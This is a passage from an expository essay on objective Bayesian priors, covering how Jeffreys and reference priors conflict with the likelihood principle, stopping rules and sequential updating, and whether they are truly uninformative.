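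Dawid uses this objection to accuse Bernardo of inconsistency. Bernardo defends Bayesian statistics with axioms of rational choice, but Dawid argues that every default prior depends on the model and so violates the likelihood principle, "a mainstay of Bayesianism". Dawid concludes that no theory with such priors "can truly be called Bayesian", though he sympathises with wanting defaults for practical reasons.

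Dawid's claim about every default prior is too strong. Statisticians could agree to use Beta(1/2, 1/2) for every experiment with a coin, whatever the stopping rule, which would satisfy both principles. This idea is harder to extend to other models. A physicist who counts k radioactive decays in a fixed time t and another who waits a time t for the k-th decay both have the likelihood λᵏe^(−λt). But Jeffreys' rule gives the two experiments different priors, so statisticians would still have to choose one for both.

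### Thoughts in the experimenter's head

The best-known complaint is that the experimenter's private intentions affect the result. In another example in Berger's article, two scientists watch a student record nine successes and three failures, and tell her to stop at the same moment. One had privately planned to take twelve observations, and the other to stop at the third failure. Berger uses the example against significance tests, which give the two scientists p-values of 0.073 and 0.034. Under Jeffreys' rule, the same data also lead them to different posterior probabilities that the success rate is below 0.5, 3.9% for one and 2.5% for the other.

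A written protocol would show which plan to use, but not why the plan should matter once the data are in. Wolpert also remarks that most experiments begin without a clear picture of when to stop. Without a definite plan, the expected sample size in Sun and Berger's formula has no definite value, so the formula cannot supply a prior.

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in the standard monograph on the likelihood principle, imagine an experimenter who dies without recording the stopping rule, so the analyst has to guess it. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, responds by asking whether a Bayesian can analyse the data if the experimenter's prior is also missing. The two cases are not quite alike, because analysts can use their own priors but cannot replace the stopping rule that ended the experiment with one of their own.

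Practising Bayesians still raise this objection. *Why won't you cheat with me?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes how readers objected when its author scaled a prior to suit the experiment's design in an earlier post. The author had thought this was the innocuous part of that post.

### Bernardo: an answer to a "what if" question

Bernardo's reply to Dawid about different quantities of interest also applies to different designs. A reference posterior describes what we could conclude if our prior knowledge had been such that the data dominated it. A different experiment produces different data, so it may need a different prior for those data to dominate. On this view, the premise that posteriors should differ only if evidence or prior knowledge differs does not apply to reference posteriors, because they do not represent anyone's knowledge. Scientists can compare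 them with their own posteriors to see how much their initial opinions matter.

The prior depends on the model but not on the observed data, so an analyst can derive it before the experiment begins. Nobody knows the result yet, so averaging over the possible results is natural. Subjective Bayesians do the same when they choose a sample size. Once the data arrive, the analyst uses only the likelihood function to update the prior.

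This timing explains why the averaging is not absurd, but the final posterior still depends on the stopping rule. The meaning of "dominated by the data" after the experiment is also unclear. For an analyst who starts from Beta(1/2, 1/2), three heads in twelve tosses change the distribution by the same amount under either plan. The plans differ only in how much other results would have changed it. Bernardo's question must therefore be about data the experiment could have produced, and a critic can ask why someone who has seen the actual result should care about them.

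The reply also implies that a reference posterior does not necessarily describe what someone should believe. In Berger's example, 3.9% and 2.5% are answers to two hypothetical questions, and the scientists cannot tell from either figure how confident they should be. Bernardo accepts this and agrees with Lindley that people who must make a decision should try to use a prior that reflects their own knowledge.

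But he doubts that they can do so in practice. Modern models can have many parameters, and he argues that most of them have no physical meaning, so hardly anyone has direct beliefs about them. A prior chosen for convenience may then contain hidden assumptions that dominate the result. Lindley partly agrees. He considers reference priors a sensible substitute until statisticians have better ways to assess beliefs about many quantities at once, although he would rather fund research on those methods. This practical defence is weakest for a single coin, because its chance of heads is easy to think about, and the conflict with the likelihood principle is also clearest in that case.

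### Does the choice of design provide evidence?

De Cristofaro (2004), in *On the foundations of likelihood principle*, and Bunouf and Lecoutre reject a different premise, that learning the design provides no information about p. They consider the design part of the evidence available before sampling, so the prior should take it into account. Bunouf and Lecoutre describe this as a way to relax the likelihood principle. But if the design is evidence, the principle can stand, because the data still contribute the same evidence and only the prior knowledge differs.

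Probability theory shows when this is possible. If f(p) describes an honest agent's beliefs before learning the design D, then

f(p | D) ∝ f(p) × P(D | p)

where P(D | p) is the probability that the experimenter would choose D if p were the true value. The agent should change the prior only if this probability varies with p.

The choice of experiment sometimes gives information about the parameter. Suppose an engineer who has seen a machine's records plans to inspect items until she finds the third defect. She may have chosen this plan because defects are rare and a fixed sample might contain none. An outsider who knows this should shift towards small values of the defect rate p. But an engineer with little time might choose the same plan only if she expected defects to appear quickly, and the outsider should then shift towards large values.

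Jeffreys' rule makes the same correction in both cases. Changing from a fixed number of trials to the third-defect plan multiplies the prior by a factor proportional to 1/√p. This factor could be justified as evidence from the choice of design only if the engineer were ten times as likely to choose the plan when p is 0.01 as when p is close to 1. The factor comes from the expected sample size, and its derivation assumes nothing about how engineers choose their plans.

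If a fair lottery chooses between the two plans, P(D | p) is 1/2 for every p, so an honest agent learns nothing about p from the choice. Jeffreys' rule still gives a different prior for each plan. Analysts who design their own experiments using only what they already know also learn nothing about p from their decision, yet the rule still makes their prior depend on the plan they choose.

The reply is correct that a design can be evidence, but this does not justify the particular priors that Jeffreys' rule produces. Bunouf and Lecoutre found that their correction is proportional to the bias of the maximum likelihood estimate, which supports the rule for a different reason, its behaviour over repeated experiments. Treating the design as evidence also requires a judgement about why the experimenter chose it, and objective priors are supposed to avoid this kind of personal input.

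### Informative stopping rules

A stopping rule can also be evidence itself. A rule is uninformative if, given the data so far, the probability of stopping does not depend on p. Both coin plans meet this condition. The number of tosses needed to get three heads gives a lot of information about p, but the likelihood function already includes it.

Lindsey gives an example in which the analyst does need to know the rule. An experimenter makes four trials and reports all of them if the fourth is a success, but only the first three if it is a failure. Suppose the report contains one success and two failures. The fourth trial must have failed, so the correct likelihood is p(1 − p)³ and, with a flat prior, the posterior mean is 0.33. An analyst who assumed that there were only three trials would use p(1 − p)² and get a mean of 0.40.

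An experimenter may also use private data about p to decide when to stop. The factors from the stopping rule then depend on p and no longer cancel. Lindsey concludes that the stopping rule principle is tenable only under strict conditions. But these examples do not refute the likelihood principle, because the correct likelihood function is the probability of everything the analyst has learned, including that the experiment stopped or that the report ended.

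A subjective Bayesian therefore has good reason to ask how an experiment ended. If the stopping rule was uninformative and the choice of plan was unrelated to p, the prior should stay the same, but Jeffreys' rule can still change it.

### Berger: a small price for objectivity

In his 2004 defence of objective Bayesian analysis, Berger accepts that model-dependent priors can violate both principles. He argues that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, and that the natural frame in statistics is the model. He therefore accepts violations of the likelihood principle as a consequence of objectivity. He adds that they tend to be "extremely minor" in practice, with different models giving nearly the same answer.

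That description is fair when the data contain many heads and tails, but with one head in ten tosses the two plans gave posterior means of 0.136 and 0.095. The difference between plans can therefore be substantial in studies of rare events, where an analyst may have only a few events to work with.

The argument about frames of reference also does not explain why the frame should include the stopping rule. An analyst could define objectivity relative to the distribution of a single toss and use Beta(1/2, 1/2) whatever the stopping rule. The main reason not to is that priors that account for the stopping rule gave limits with more accurate coverage when heads were rare. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle would not count that accuracy as evidence about p, although it may still be a good reason to choose a procedure for repeated use.

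Berger also argues that subjective Bayesians are inconsistent in practice. Experts can specify only a few features of a prior, and analysts often fill in the rest with a conjugate prior, one whose posterior belongs to the same family. Conjugate families depend on the model, so the same expert may end up with different priors for the same quantity in different experiments. This weakens the claim that subjective Bayes is a coherent alternative in practice. However, the argument does not apply to the two coin plans, because the Beta family is conjugate for both. A subjective Bayesian who notices an inconsistency can also correct it, whereas Jeffreys' rule requires different priors for the two plans.

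### Rejecting the likelihood principle

Frequentists reject the first premise. Mayo's blog post *a weekend to binge read the strong likelihood principle* (2023) explains that p-values and confidence levels depend on the probabilities of data that did not occur, so methods based on them violate the principle. Frequentists use these methods to control errors. In a simulation in Colling and Szűcs's *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018), checking for significance after every observation from the tenth to the thousandth produced a false positive in about 46% of experiments. If good evidence must come from a procedure that rarely misleads, the stopping rule affects how strong the evidence is.

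Other critics argue that the likelihood function leaves out evidence about whether the model is right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science*, compare two samples that supposedly come from a normal distribution with variance 1. One looks normal and has mean zero, and the other is all zeros. Both give the same likelihood function for the mean, but the second clearly does not fit the model. Lindsey gives a similar example, a series of coin tosses in which exactly four tails follow every head. The likelihood function is the same as for an irregular series with the same counts, although the pattern suggests that the tosses are not independent. These examples are good reasons to check the model, but they do not show that the stopping rule matters when the model is correct, which is the case the likelihood principle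 addresses.

An objective Bayesian who rejects the likelihood principle loses a common argument against p-values, because the example of the two scientists counts against Jeffreys' rule as well. By Birnbaum's theorem, the objective Bayesian must also give up sufficiency or conditionality in some cases. Bernardo considers it essential that any objective method give the same result from the full data as from a sufficient statistic, so conditionality seems to be the one to give up.

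The lottery between the two coin plans shows what this involves. The expected number of tosses in the combined experiment is half of 12 + 3/p. By Sun and Berger's formula, the Jeffreys prior for that experiment is proportional to

√(1 + 4p) / (p√(1 − p))

After three heads in twelve tosses, applying the rule to the whole experiment, including the lottery, gives a posterior mean of 0.254 whichever plan was selected. This is consistent with the sufficiency principle. But applying the rule only to the selected plan gives 0.269 or 0.240, depending on the plan, so the rule violates the conditionality principle.

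Most people would probably ignore the lottery, just as the employee ignores the instruments left in the cupboard. An analyst who ignores it would give different posteriors to two results that have the same value of a sufficient statistic for the combined experiment. Rejecting the likelihood principle allows the prior to depend on the experiment, but the analyst must still decide whether the experiment began with the lottery or with the first toss.

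## Combining experiments: the conflict with Bayesian updating

Scientists often learn about the same quantity from several experiments. Bayesians normally combine the results by conditioning on each in turn, and with a single fixed prior the order makes no difference. But if the prior depends on the experiment's design, experiments with different designs can give different priors, and the final answer can depend on which prior the analyst uses.

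### Two experiments on one coin

In experiment A, ten tosses of a coin give three heads. In experiment B, someone tosses the same coin until the first head, which comes on the fourth toss. If p is the probability of heads, the likelihoods are p³(1 − p)⁷ and p(1 − p)³, and their product is p⁴(1 − p)¹⁰. Jeffreys' rule gives the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2) for A and the prior 1/(p√(1 − p)) for B.

An analyst who starts with A has the posterior Beta(3.5, 7.5), which becomes Beta(4.5, 10.5) after adding B's data. An analyst who starts with B has Beta(1, 3.5), which becomes Beta(4, 10.5) after adding A's data. Both analysts used the same model, the same fourteen tosses and the same rule, but their posteriors differ.

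A third analyst treats A and B as one experiment, with total Fisher information

10/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(p²(1 − p)) = (10p + 1)/(p²(1 − p))

and the prior is proportional to √(10p + 1)/(p√(1 − p)). The posterior is no longer a Beta distribution, but numerical integration gives its mean.

| How the analyst combines A and B | Posterior | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A's prior, then both sets of data | Beta(4.5, 10.5) | 0.300 |
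| B's prior, then both sets of data | Beta(4, 10.5) | 0.276 |
| One prior for the combined experiment | Beta(4, 10.5) reweighted by √(10p + 1) | 0.293 |
| Multiplying the two separate posteriors | Beta(3.5, 10) | 0.259 |

The last row shows the result of multiplying two published posteriors, a mistake a reader could easily make. The product includes both priors, so the result is lower than any of the others.

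Lewis (2013), in *Modification of Bayesian Updating*, proves in general that the final posterior is proportional to the combined likelihood times the square root of the Fisher information of whichever experiment comes first. The two orders therefore give the same posterior only if one experiment's information function is a constant multiple of the other's. Any two experiments with fixed numbers of tosses meet this condition. The disagreement shrinks as data accumulate. If A had given 30 heads in 100 tosses, the first two means would have been 0.300 and 0.297.

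### Seidenfeld's argument

In *Why I Am Not an Objective Bayesian* (1979), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that rules of this kind are incompatible with conditionalization. He was responding to Roger Rosenkrantz, who had defended both invariance rules such as Jeffreys' and the principle of maximum entropy. Invariance rules and maximum entropy conflict with conditionalization for different reasons.

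The case against invariance rules does not need a stopping rule. Suppose a researcher wants to know the edge length ℓ of a hollow cube. She can measure the edge directly, with a normal error of standard deviation 1 cm, or fill the cube with water and measure its volume, with a normal error of standard deviation 300 cm³. Jeffreys' rule gives a prior that is flat in ℓ for the edge measurement. For the volume measurement it gives a prior that is flat in ℓ³, which is proportional to ℓ² on the scale of ℓ. The argument then needs four premises:

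- **The rule.** Someone who knows nothing relevant about the cube takes the prior that Jeffreys' rule gives for the first measurement.
- **Neutral choice.** Deciding which measurement to make first provides no information about the cube.
- **Conditionalization.** The posterior after the first measurement is the prior for the second.
- **Same evidence, same conclusion.** People who start with the same knowledge and obtain the same two readings should reach the same posterior.

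Suppose the readings are 10 cm and 1,000 cm³. A researcher who measures the edge first ends with a posterior mean of 9.93 cm, and one who measures the volume first ends with 10.03 cm. By neutral choice, they started with the same knowledge, so the last premise requires their posteriors to agree. The four premises therefore contradict one another, even though the gap between the means is small compared with the posterior standard deviation of about 0.7 cm.

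Jeffreys' proof of invariance does not apply here, because it covers only relabelling the parameter within one experiment. Measuring the volume is a different experiment, with a different Fisher information.

Maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalization even when there is no sampling model. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, among all the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the one with the largest entropy. Take a three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 3. Without any constraint, the principle gives each face probability 1/3. If the analyst learns that the die's long-run average is m, it gives the faces probabilities proportional to x, x² and x³, with x chosen to produce that average. The probability of a 2 is then

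1/(1 + x + 1/x)

which equals 1/3 if m is 2 and is smaller for every other m. With an average of 1.5 or 2.5, for example, it is 0.268.

Conditionalization requires the probability of a 2 before learning m to equal the average of its possible values afterwards, weighted by the probability of each m. Those values never exceed 1/3 and reach it only when m = 2, so their average can be 1/3 only if all the weight is on m = 2. The analyst must therefore have been certain in advance that the long-run average was 2, although the principle was supposed to represent having no such information. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a result of this kind in 1971.

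This second argument does not apply to Jeffreys' rule, which takes no such constraints. A defender of Jeffreys' priors has to answer only the argument about the cube, and can do so by giving up one of its premises.

### One prior for the whole programme

Lewis changes the updating method so that the analyst keeps two running records, the product of all the likelihoods and the sum of all the Fisher informations. After each experiment, she computes a new prior from the total information and applies Bayes' theorem once to all the data. The order of the experiments then has no effect, because sums and products don't depend on order. This method gives 0.293 for the coin and 9.97 cm for the cube.

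In numerical tests of two cases, Lewis found that the posterior probabilities from this method matched coverage better than those from ordinary updating. The method also works for reference priors that depend on the model only through the Fisher information. But it can't be applied with only an old posterior, because many combinations of likelihood and Fisher information can produce the same posterior.

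Lewis and Grünwald (2017), in *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence*, combined evidence from modern temperature records and past climates to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They analysed all the evidence in a single step so that the result would not depend on the order of updating. Their median estimate was 1.87 K, with a 5–95% range of 1.1 to 4.05 K, and a frequentist likelihood-ratio method gave effectively identical results. This agreement gives some support to their prior, but it cannot reveal errors in the evidence, because both methods used the same evidence.

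The drawback is that plans for future experiments affect the analysis of present data. After A alone, the posterior mean for the coin is 0.318. If the analyst then learns that B will follow and switches to the prior for both experiments, the posterior mean drops to 0.309 before anyone tosses the coin again.

Someone who bets according to these probabilities would lose money because of the drop. She would pay 31.8 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss lands heads, then sell it back for 30.9 cents after hearing about B. A bookmaker who controls the announcement could do this with as many tickets as she will buy. She could avoid the loss by deriving the prior for the whole programme of experiments before it begins, but few scientists know every later experiment that will be done on a quantity, and some planned experiments never take place.

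The experimenter may also decide whether to run B after seeing the results of A. If they run B only when A gives few heads, B's contribution to the total information must be multiplied by the probability of running B, which depends on p. The prior then depends on this decision rule as well as on the two designs.

### The first experiment decides

Another solution is to use Jeffreys' rule once, for the first experiment, and update by Bayes' theorem from then on. Each analyst's probabilities are then consistent over time, and plans for later experiments don't affect them. But this approach gives up the agreement between analysts that objective priors were meant to secure. If two laboratories start from different priors because they received the same reports in a different order, their posteriors will still differ after both have seen all the reports.

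The choice of which experiment to start from can also be hard to justify. A small pilot study may come first only because it was cheap, but its design would determine the prior for every large study that followed. Someone who receives the reports of two experiments on the same day has no first experiment to start from. Using chronological order settles these cases by convention, but then conclusions about the coin depend on the order in which the experiments were run.

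The usual reasons for using Jeffreys' prior also weaken after the first experiment. The prior for A maximises the missing information in repetitions of A, and its credible limits have accurate coverage under A's design. Neither property carries over to a combination of A and B, because the combined Fisher information varies differently with the parameter. The problem is minor when A provides most of the data, but becomes serious if A was only a pilot study.

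### Reports that stand alone

Bernardo's view of reference posteriors suggests giving up conditionalizing from one report to the next. If each reference posterior is the answer to a hypothetical question about its own experiment, and not anyone's current state of belief, then the posterior from A need not serve as the prior for B. To combine the experiments, the analyst returns to the data and derives a new reference prior for the combined experiment.

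Recomputing the prior for the combined experiments removes the contradiction, but it gives up one of the main attractions of Bayesian statistics, that a posterior sums up what is known so far and can be updated directly with new data. Reports must include the likelihood functions and enough detail about the designs to recompute the prior, and the combined analysis goes out of date with each new experiment. This may be acceptable for a scientific journal, since authors can publish their data. But a doctor who has to choose a treatment between one trial and the next, or an engineer who monitors a machine every day, needs probabilities that can be updated as data come in.

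Subjective Bayesians can keep conditionalization because they reject the rule that derives the prior from the experiment. Their prior for the cube does not depend on the measuring instrument, so the two researchers start with the same prior, though they still have to find it.

### Stopping after a look at the results

Optional stopping means looking at the results so far before deciding whether to collect more data. It raises the same problem within a single study, because each look divides the data into an earlier part and a later part that may never be collected. In *Is Optional Stopping Really No Problem for Bayesians?*, Göppert, Szillat and colleagues note that optional stopping is especially useful when samples are costly, but that standard frequentist tests lose their error guarantees under it. Bayesians often reply that optional stopping does not affect their methods.

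The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended that reply in 2014 with simulations of Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis, averaged over that hypothesis's prior, divided by the same quantity for another hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start with equal probability, it equals the posterior odds. Rouder compared a normal mean of zero with a mean drawn from a standard normal prior, and stopped sampling when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. The odds remained calibrated, since among simulated experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1 for a hypothesis, that hypothesis had generated the data about ten times as often as the other.

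This happens for any stopping rule if the prior is fixed. Every data set with odds of 10 to 1 is ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, and so is any collection of such data sets. The stopping rule only determines which data sets are in the collection.

*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) argues that this guarantee means little for default priors. It describes an average over parameter values drawn from the prior, so it matters mainly to people who believe the prior. For a coin, Beta(1/2, 1/2) makes values of p within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as values between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed this prior should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior for testing, and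 most declined.

They therefore also checked whether the odds stay calibrated when the parameter has a fixed value. Their main example was a Bayesian t-test of whether a fertiliser changes the mean height of wheat from 1 metre, with an unknown standard deviation σ. The default prior is 1/σ for σ and a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution for the effect, measured in units of σ. The odds stayed calibrated for every fixed σ, with or without optional stopping, because rescaling all the measurements leaves the Bayes factor unchanged.

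It did not hold for a fixed effect. With a true mean of 1.3 metres and σ equal to 1, the calculated odds were somewhat off with ten observations and much further off with optional stopping. Experiments that stopped early overstated the evidence on average. One likely reason is that a few nearly identical measurements look like a huge effect with little scatter. The Cauchy prior allows for such an effect, but a true effect of 0.3 rarely produces such measurements.

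Frequentists ask for a different guarantee, a limit on false positives. If the null hypothesis specifies the distribution of the data completely, such as p = 0.5 for a coin, the Bayes factor against it averages 1 when it is true, however the experimenter decides to stop. A quantity that cannot be negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in twenty. Rejecting the null hypothesis at odds of 20 to 1 therefore produces false positives in at most 5% of experiments. With unknown nuisance parameters, this limit survives in some default tests but not in others:

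| Guarantee under optional stopping | t-test | Linear regression | 2 × 2 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds calibrated on average over the prior | holds | undefined | undefined |
| Odds calibrated for each fixed σ or other nuisance parameter | holds | holds | fails |
| Odds calibrated for each fixed effect | fails | fails | fails |
| Limit on false positives | holds | holds | fails |

In *Optional stopping with Bayes factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2021) give the general proofs, with particularly strong results for nuisance parameters that shift or stretch the data. They conclude that performance under optional stopping depends on the model, the priors and the purpose of the analysis. So the claim that "optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians" holds for default tests in some cases but not in others.

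### When nobody knows the design

Some entries in the table are undefined because the default priors for those tests depend on the design. For regression, de Heide and Grünwald imagine a researcher who gives each of twenty pots of wheat a different dose of fertiliser and plans to add another pot at each dose. She looks at the results after adding three of the extra pots. The default prior for the effect of the dose has a variance proportional to the number of pots divided by the sum of the squared doses. This variance is about 14% larger for the 23 pots she has than for the 40 she planned.

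She could use the prior for the pots she has so far, but then the prior changes every time she looks at the data, so the odds can't be calibrated against a single prior. If she instead uses the prior for the full plan and later adds pots to it, she will have computed her earlier results with the wrong prior.

The default test for a 2 × 2 table has the same difficulty, since its prior depends on which totals the experimenter fixed in advance. De Heide and Grünwald point out that its inventors, Gunel and Dickey, gave it a subjective interpretation that avoids the conflict. Under that interpretation, learning the planned sample size can change the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and this exactly offsets the change in the other priors, so the posterior is the same under every plan. But users of default tests usually start with even odds whether or not the sample size was fixed, and they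 can't do that under this interpretation.

A change of plan midway is harder still. Suppose an experimenter plans to toss a coin twelve times, gets two heads, and decides to continue until the third head, which comes on toss sixteen. In Sun and Berger's formula, the prior depends on the expected number of tosses, which depends on what she would have done after other results. If she would have continued to the third head after any count below three, the expected number of tosses grows like 3/p for small p, and the posterior mean is 0.188. If she would have stopped at twelve tosses with no heads or one, the expected number stays close to twelve for small p, and the posterior mean is 0.203.

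The sixteen tosses are the same in both cases, and she may not know which description is right, because she never had to decide what to do after one head. Writing down a complete plan before the first toss would settle this for her own experiment, but it would not help the next laboratory, which has its own design and wants to combine its data with hers.

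## Are these priors uninformative?

Statisticians often call Jeffreys and reference priors "noninformative", but the word has several meanings, which users often conflate. A prior that added nothing of its own would at least make the conflicts with the likelihood principle and with conditionalization less serious. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* adopts objective priors, saying that they convey minimal prior information and let the data dominate, and lists a flat prior, Jeffreys' prior and a reference prior as examples. These three priors generally differ, so they cannot all be minimal in the same sense.

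### Four meanings of the word

A prior might count as uninformative because it expresses no belief, favours no value of the parameter, has little effect on the posterior, or maximises the missing information.

| Meaning | Jeffreys' rule | Reference prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses no belief | no | no |
| Favours no value | only on the scale where the Fisher information is constant | the same in regular one-parameter models; yes for a finite list |
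| Has little effect on the posterior | usually, with one parameter and plenty of data | usually, for the parameter of interest and with plenty of data |
| Maximises missing information | yes in regular one-parameter models | yes, by definition, for the parameter of interest |

No probability distribution can express the absence of belief, because every distribution assigns a definite probability to every statement about the parameter. Whether a prior favours some values depends on the scale used for the parameter, as we saw with the flat prior.

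A prior's effect on the posterior depends on the data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, compare 40 successes in 75 trials with 75 successes in 75. With 40 successes, the posterior mean of p is 0.533 under Beta(1/2, 1/2) and 0.532 under the flat prior. With 75 successes, the probability that the next trial fails is 0.66% under Beta(1/2, 1/2) and 1.30% under the flat prior, about twice as high. An analyst cannot know before the experiment which kind of data they will get.

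### Betting on the ends of the scale

Under Beta(1/2, 1/2), the probability that p is below c is (2/π) arcsin √c. For c = 0.01 this is 6.4%, so by symmetry the prior puts 12.8% of its mass within 0.01 of 0 or 1, compared with 2% for the flat prior. It also gives a 35% probability that ten tosses will all land the same way, compared with 18% under the flat prior and 0.2% for a fair coin.

Hardly anyone would bet this way on a coin from a stranger's pocket, and de Heide and Grünwald note that the default priors most Bayesians use do not directly translate into a willingness to bet. But people know a lot about coins. Suppose instead that p is the chance that a sample of a new compound dissolves in water. Nearly all samples will probably behave alike, so a 12.8% probability that p is near 0 or 1 looks too low. Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior in both cases because the sampling model is the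 same. Someone who knew nothing about the process would have no reason to prefer 12.8% to 2%, or to bet at odds based on either.

The prior puts extra mass near 0 and 1 because tosses let us distinguish values of p more finely there than in the middle. This property of the experiment gives no reason to expect coins with extreme values of p.

Bernardo concedes that these priors do not describe ignorance. In a dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla titled *Non-informative priors do not exist*, he said that any prior reflects some form of knowledge. He explained the title by saying that no single prior can be minimally informative about both a set of normal means and their sum of squares. He claims only that a reference prior lets the data dominate the answer to one question. Dawid, who rejected much of Bernardo's theory, fully agreed with the title.

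*Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors can be useful, for example because they give well-calibrated intervals, but warns against treating them as objective prior knowledge. It advises anyone who wants to use Bayesian methods to start from a prior with scientific, subjective or empirical content.

### Can one number measure information?

Reference priors do maximise the quantity called missing information, but it may not be a good measure of information. In his comment on the dialogue, Cox asked whether a single number can capture the amount of information in a distribution. One reason for doubt is that the measure ignores what the information is about. Under the flat prior, learning whether p is above 0.5 and learning whether its third decimal digit is odd or even each provide log 2 nats, but few people would value them equally.

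The prior also depends on how information is measured. Ghosh showed that the chi-square divergence leads to Beta(1/4, 1/4). That prior puts 34% of its mass within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Bernardo replied to Cox that he considers the logarithmic measure crucial because it makes statistical inference a special case of decision theory. For an analyst with a specific decision to make, he had proposed maximising the missing utility instead. This position is coherent, but it means that whether a prior is "minimally informative" depends on a loss function as well as on the model and the parameter of interest.

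*Bayesimax Theory* (2025) objects that reference priors maximise the information expected from the data but ignore how much uncertainty the prior contains. It proposes minimising the total information from the prior and the data together. For a single coin toss, the expected information from the data is 0.307 nats under Jeffreys' prior and 0.193 under the flat prior. But if uncertainty is measured by ordinary entropy on the scale of p, Jeffreys' prior also starts with less of it, and the flat prior leaves 0.355 nats more after the toss. Unlike missing information, the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the scale, so this version of the comparison has the same problem as flat priors.

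J. K. Ghosh questioned the measure's comparison of the posterior with the prior. After many repetitions of the experiment, the posterior is almost a single spike, and he likened the comparison to one between a mouse and an elephant, a phrase he adapted from the statistician D. Basu. He explained that the criterion still gives sensible results because the expected information splits into a large term that is the same for every prior and a small term that does not grow with the data and determines the choice of prior. Dropping the large term amounts to what Ghosh called inflating the mouse, which means magnifying the posterior until it is about as wide as the prior.

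Bernardo answered that the maximisation also works in models that have no Fisher information. This makes the criterion more general, but does not explain why the prior that maximises it should be a good starting point when there are a few dozen observations.

### When the number of tosses is fixed

In *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017), Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues choose the prior that maximises the information expected from the data the experiment will actually produce, rather than from unlimited repetitions. For each value of p, they consider the divergence between the distribution of the data given p and the average of that distribution over the prior. Under the best prior, this divergence is the same at every value of p where the prior puts weight, and no larger anywhere else. With finite data, the divergence is a smooth curve that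 usually reaches its maximum at only a few points, so the best prior is discrete.

For one toss, the points are 0 and 1, with equal probability. For two tosses, solving the condition gives a probability of 15/34, or 44%, to each of 0 and 1 and 12% to 0.5. The analyst can then expect to gain 0.754 nats of information, compared with 0.330 under the flat prior. But after two heads she is 94% sure that the coin always lands heads, and after one head and one tail she is certain that it is exactly fair.

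Nobody would hold these beliefs about a coin, although Mattingly and colleagues call such a prior maximally uninformative because it leaves the most room for learning. The prior also worsens the conflict with conditionalization. An analyst who plans a single toss and gets a head becomes certain that p is 1, so a tail on an unplanned second toss would have probability zero. To avoid this, she has to change the prior whenever the number of tosses changes, whereas Jeffreys' rule gives the same prior for any fixed number of tosses. Mattingly and colleagues accept that the prior must change, and treat a longer run of the same experiment as a different experiment.

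The discreteness matters less as data accumulate. Mattingly and colleagues report a scaling law in which the number of points grows faster than the precision improves, and a related paper, *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017), derives it. With a hundred times as many tosses, the posterior is about ten times narrower, but the average gap between points is about 22 times smaller. Mattingly and colleagues therefore compare the discreteness to rounding a parameter to as many digits as the experiment can measure. The true value will almost certainly fall between the points, but they do not regard this as a flaw because the data could not reveal the difference.

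### Many parameters that the data barely measure

Models with many parameters are the main reason to take finite data seriously. In many scientific models, the data determine a few combinations of parameters well, while most of the others hardly affect the predictions. Jeffreys' rule assigns probability by volume, which depends on every parameter, including those whose effects are too small to measure.

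*Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) illustrates the problem with a cone whose length is 50 times the standard deviation of the measurement error. The parameter θ is the distance from the tip, measured in standard deviations. The cone can have any number of other dimensions, say 25, each widening steadily from zero at the tip to one standard deviation at the far end. The experiment can hardly detect any of these widths, but together they make the cross-section grow as θ²⁵, so Jeffreys' prior puts 93.5% of its probability in the last tenth of the cone. A reading of 10 then gives a posterior mean of about 12.

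Their main example is a radioactive source containing several isotopes in equal proportions. The expected reading at time t is the average of e^(−kt) over the isotopes, where k is an isotope's decay rate. They fitted models with 1 to 26 unknown rates to readings at the same 26 times, with the same measurement error. With three rates, Jeffreys' prior led to a reasonable fit. With 26, it pulled the posterior's predictions more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit. The expected information from the whole 26-rate experiment was less than one bit, although Jeffreys' prior is usually justified as maximising expected information in the long run. Under the discrete prior for finite data, adding rates beyond the third made almost no difference.

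Abbott and Machta also measure bias by the largest amount by which the divergence at any parameter value exceeds its average under the prior. This worst-case bias is zero for the finite-data prior. For Jeffreys' prior they found:

| Model | Unknown rates | Worst-case bias |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive source | 26 | more than 500 bits |
| Simple enzyme reaction | 3 | about 14 bits |
| Enzyme reaction with two substrates | 8 | about 28 bits |

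Enough data would remove the problem, but collecting it is seldom practical. Abbott and Machta note that some parameter combinations commonly have effects 10¹⁰ times smaller than those of the most important combination. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of repetitions, measuring them as precisely as that combination would take 10²⁰ repetitions. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) likewise concludes that Jeffreys' prior is not agnostic about the parameters.

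These results count against the determinant rule, which objective Bayesians already distrust when there are several parameters. Reference priors can do better. If θ is the parameter of interest in the cone, the conditional prior for the other 25 parameters is uniform for every θ, and none of them affects how precisely one can estimate θ. The reference prior for θ is therefore flat, and a reading of 10 gives a posterior mean of 10. But the analyst has to know that θ is the parameter that matters. Abbott and Machta point out that in models of biological reactions or the climate, it is often unclear which details one can safely ignore.

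Their own prior is hard to compute, and exact formulas exist only for extremely simple models. They also tried a conventional lognormal prior for each decay rate, chosen mostly for convenience. It did better than Jeffreys' prior when there were many rates, although its performance also declined as they added more.

### Judging a prior by its predictions

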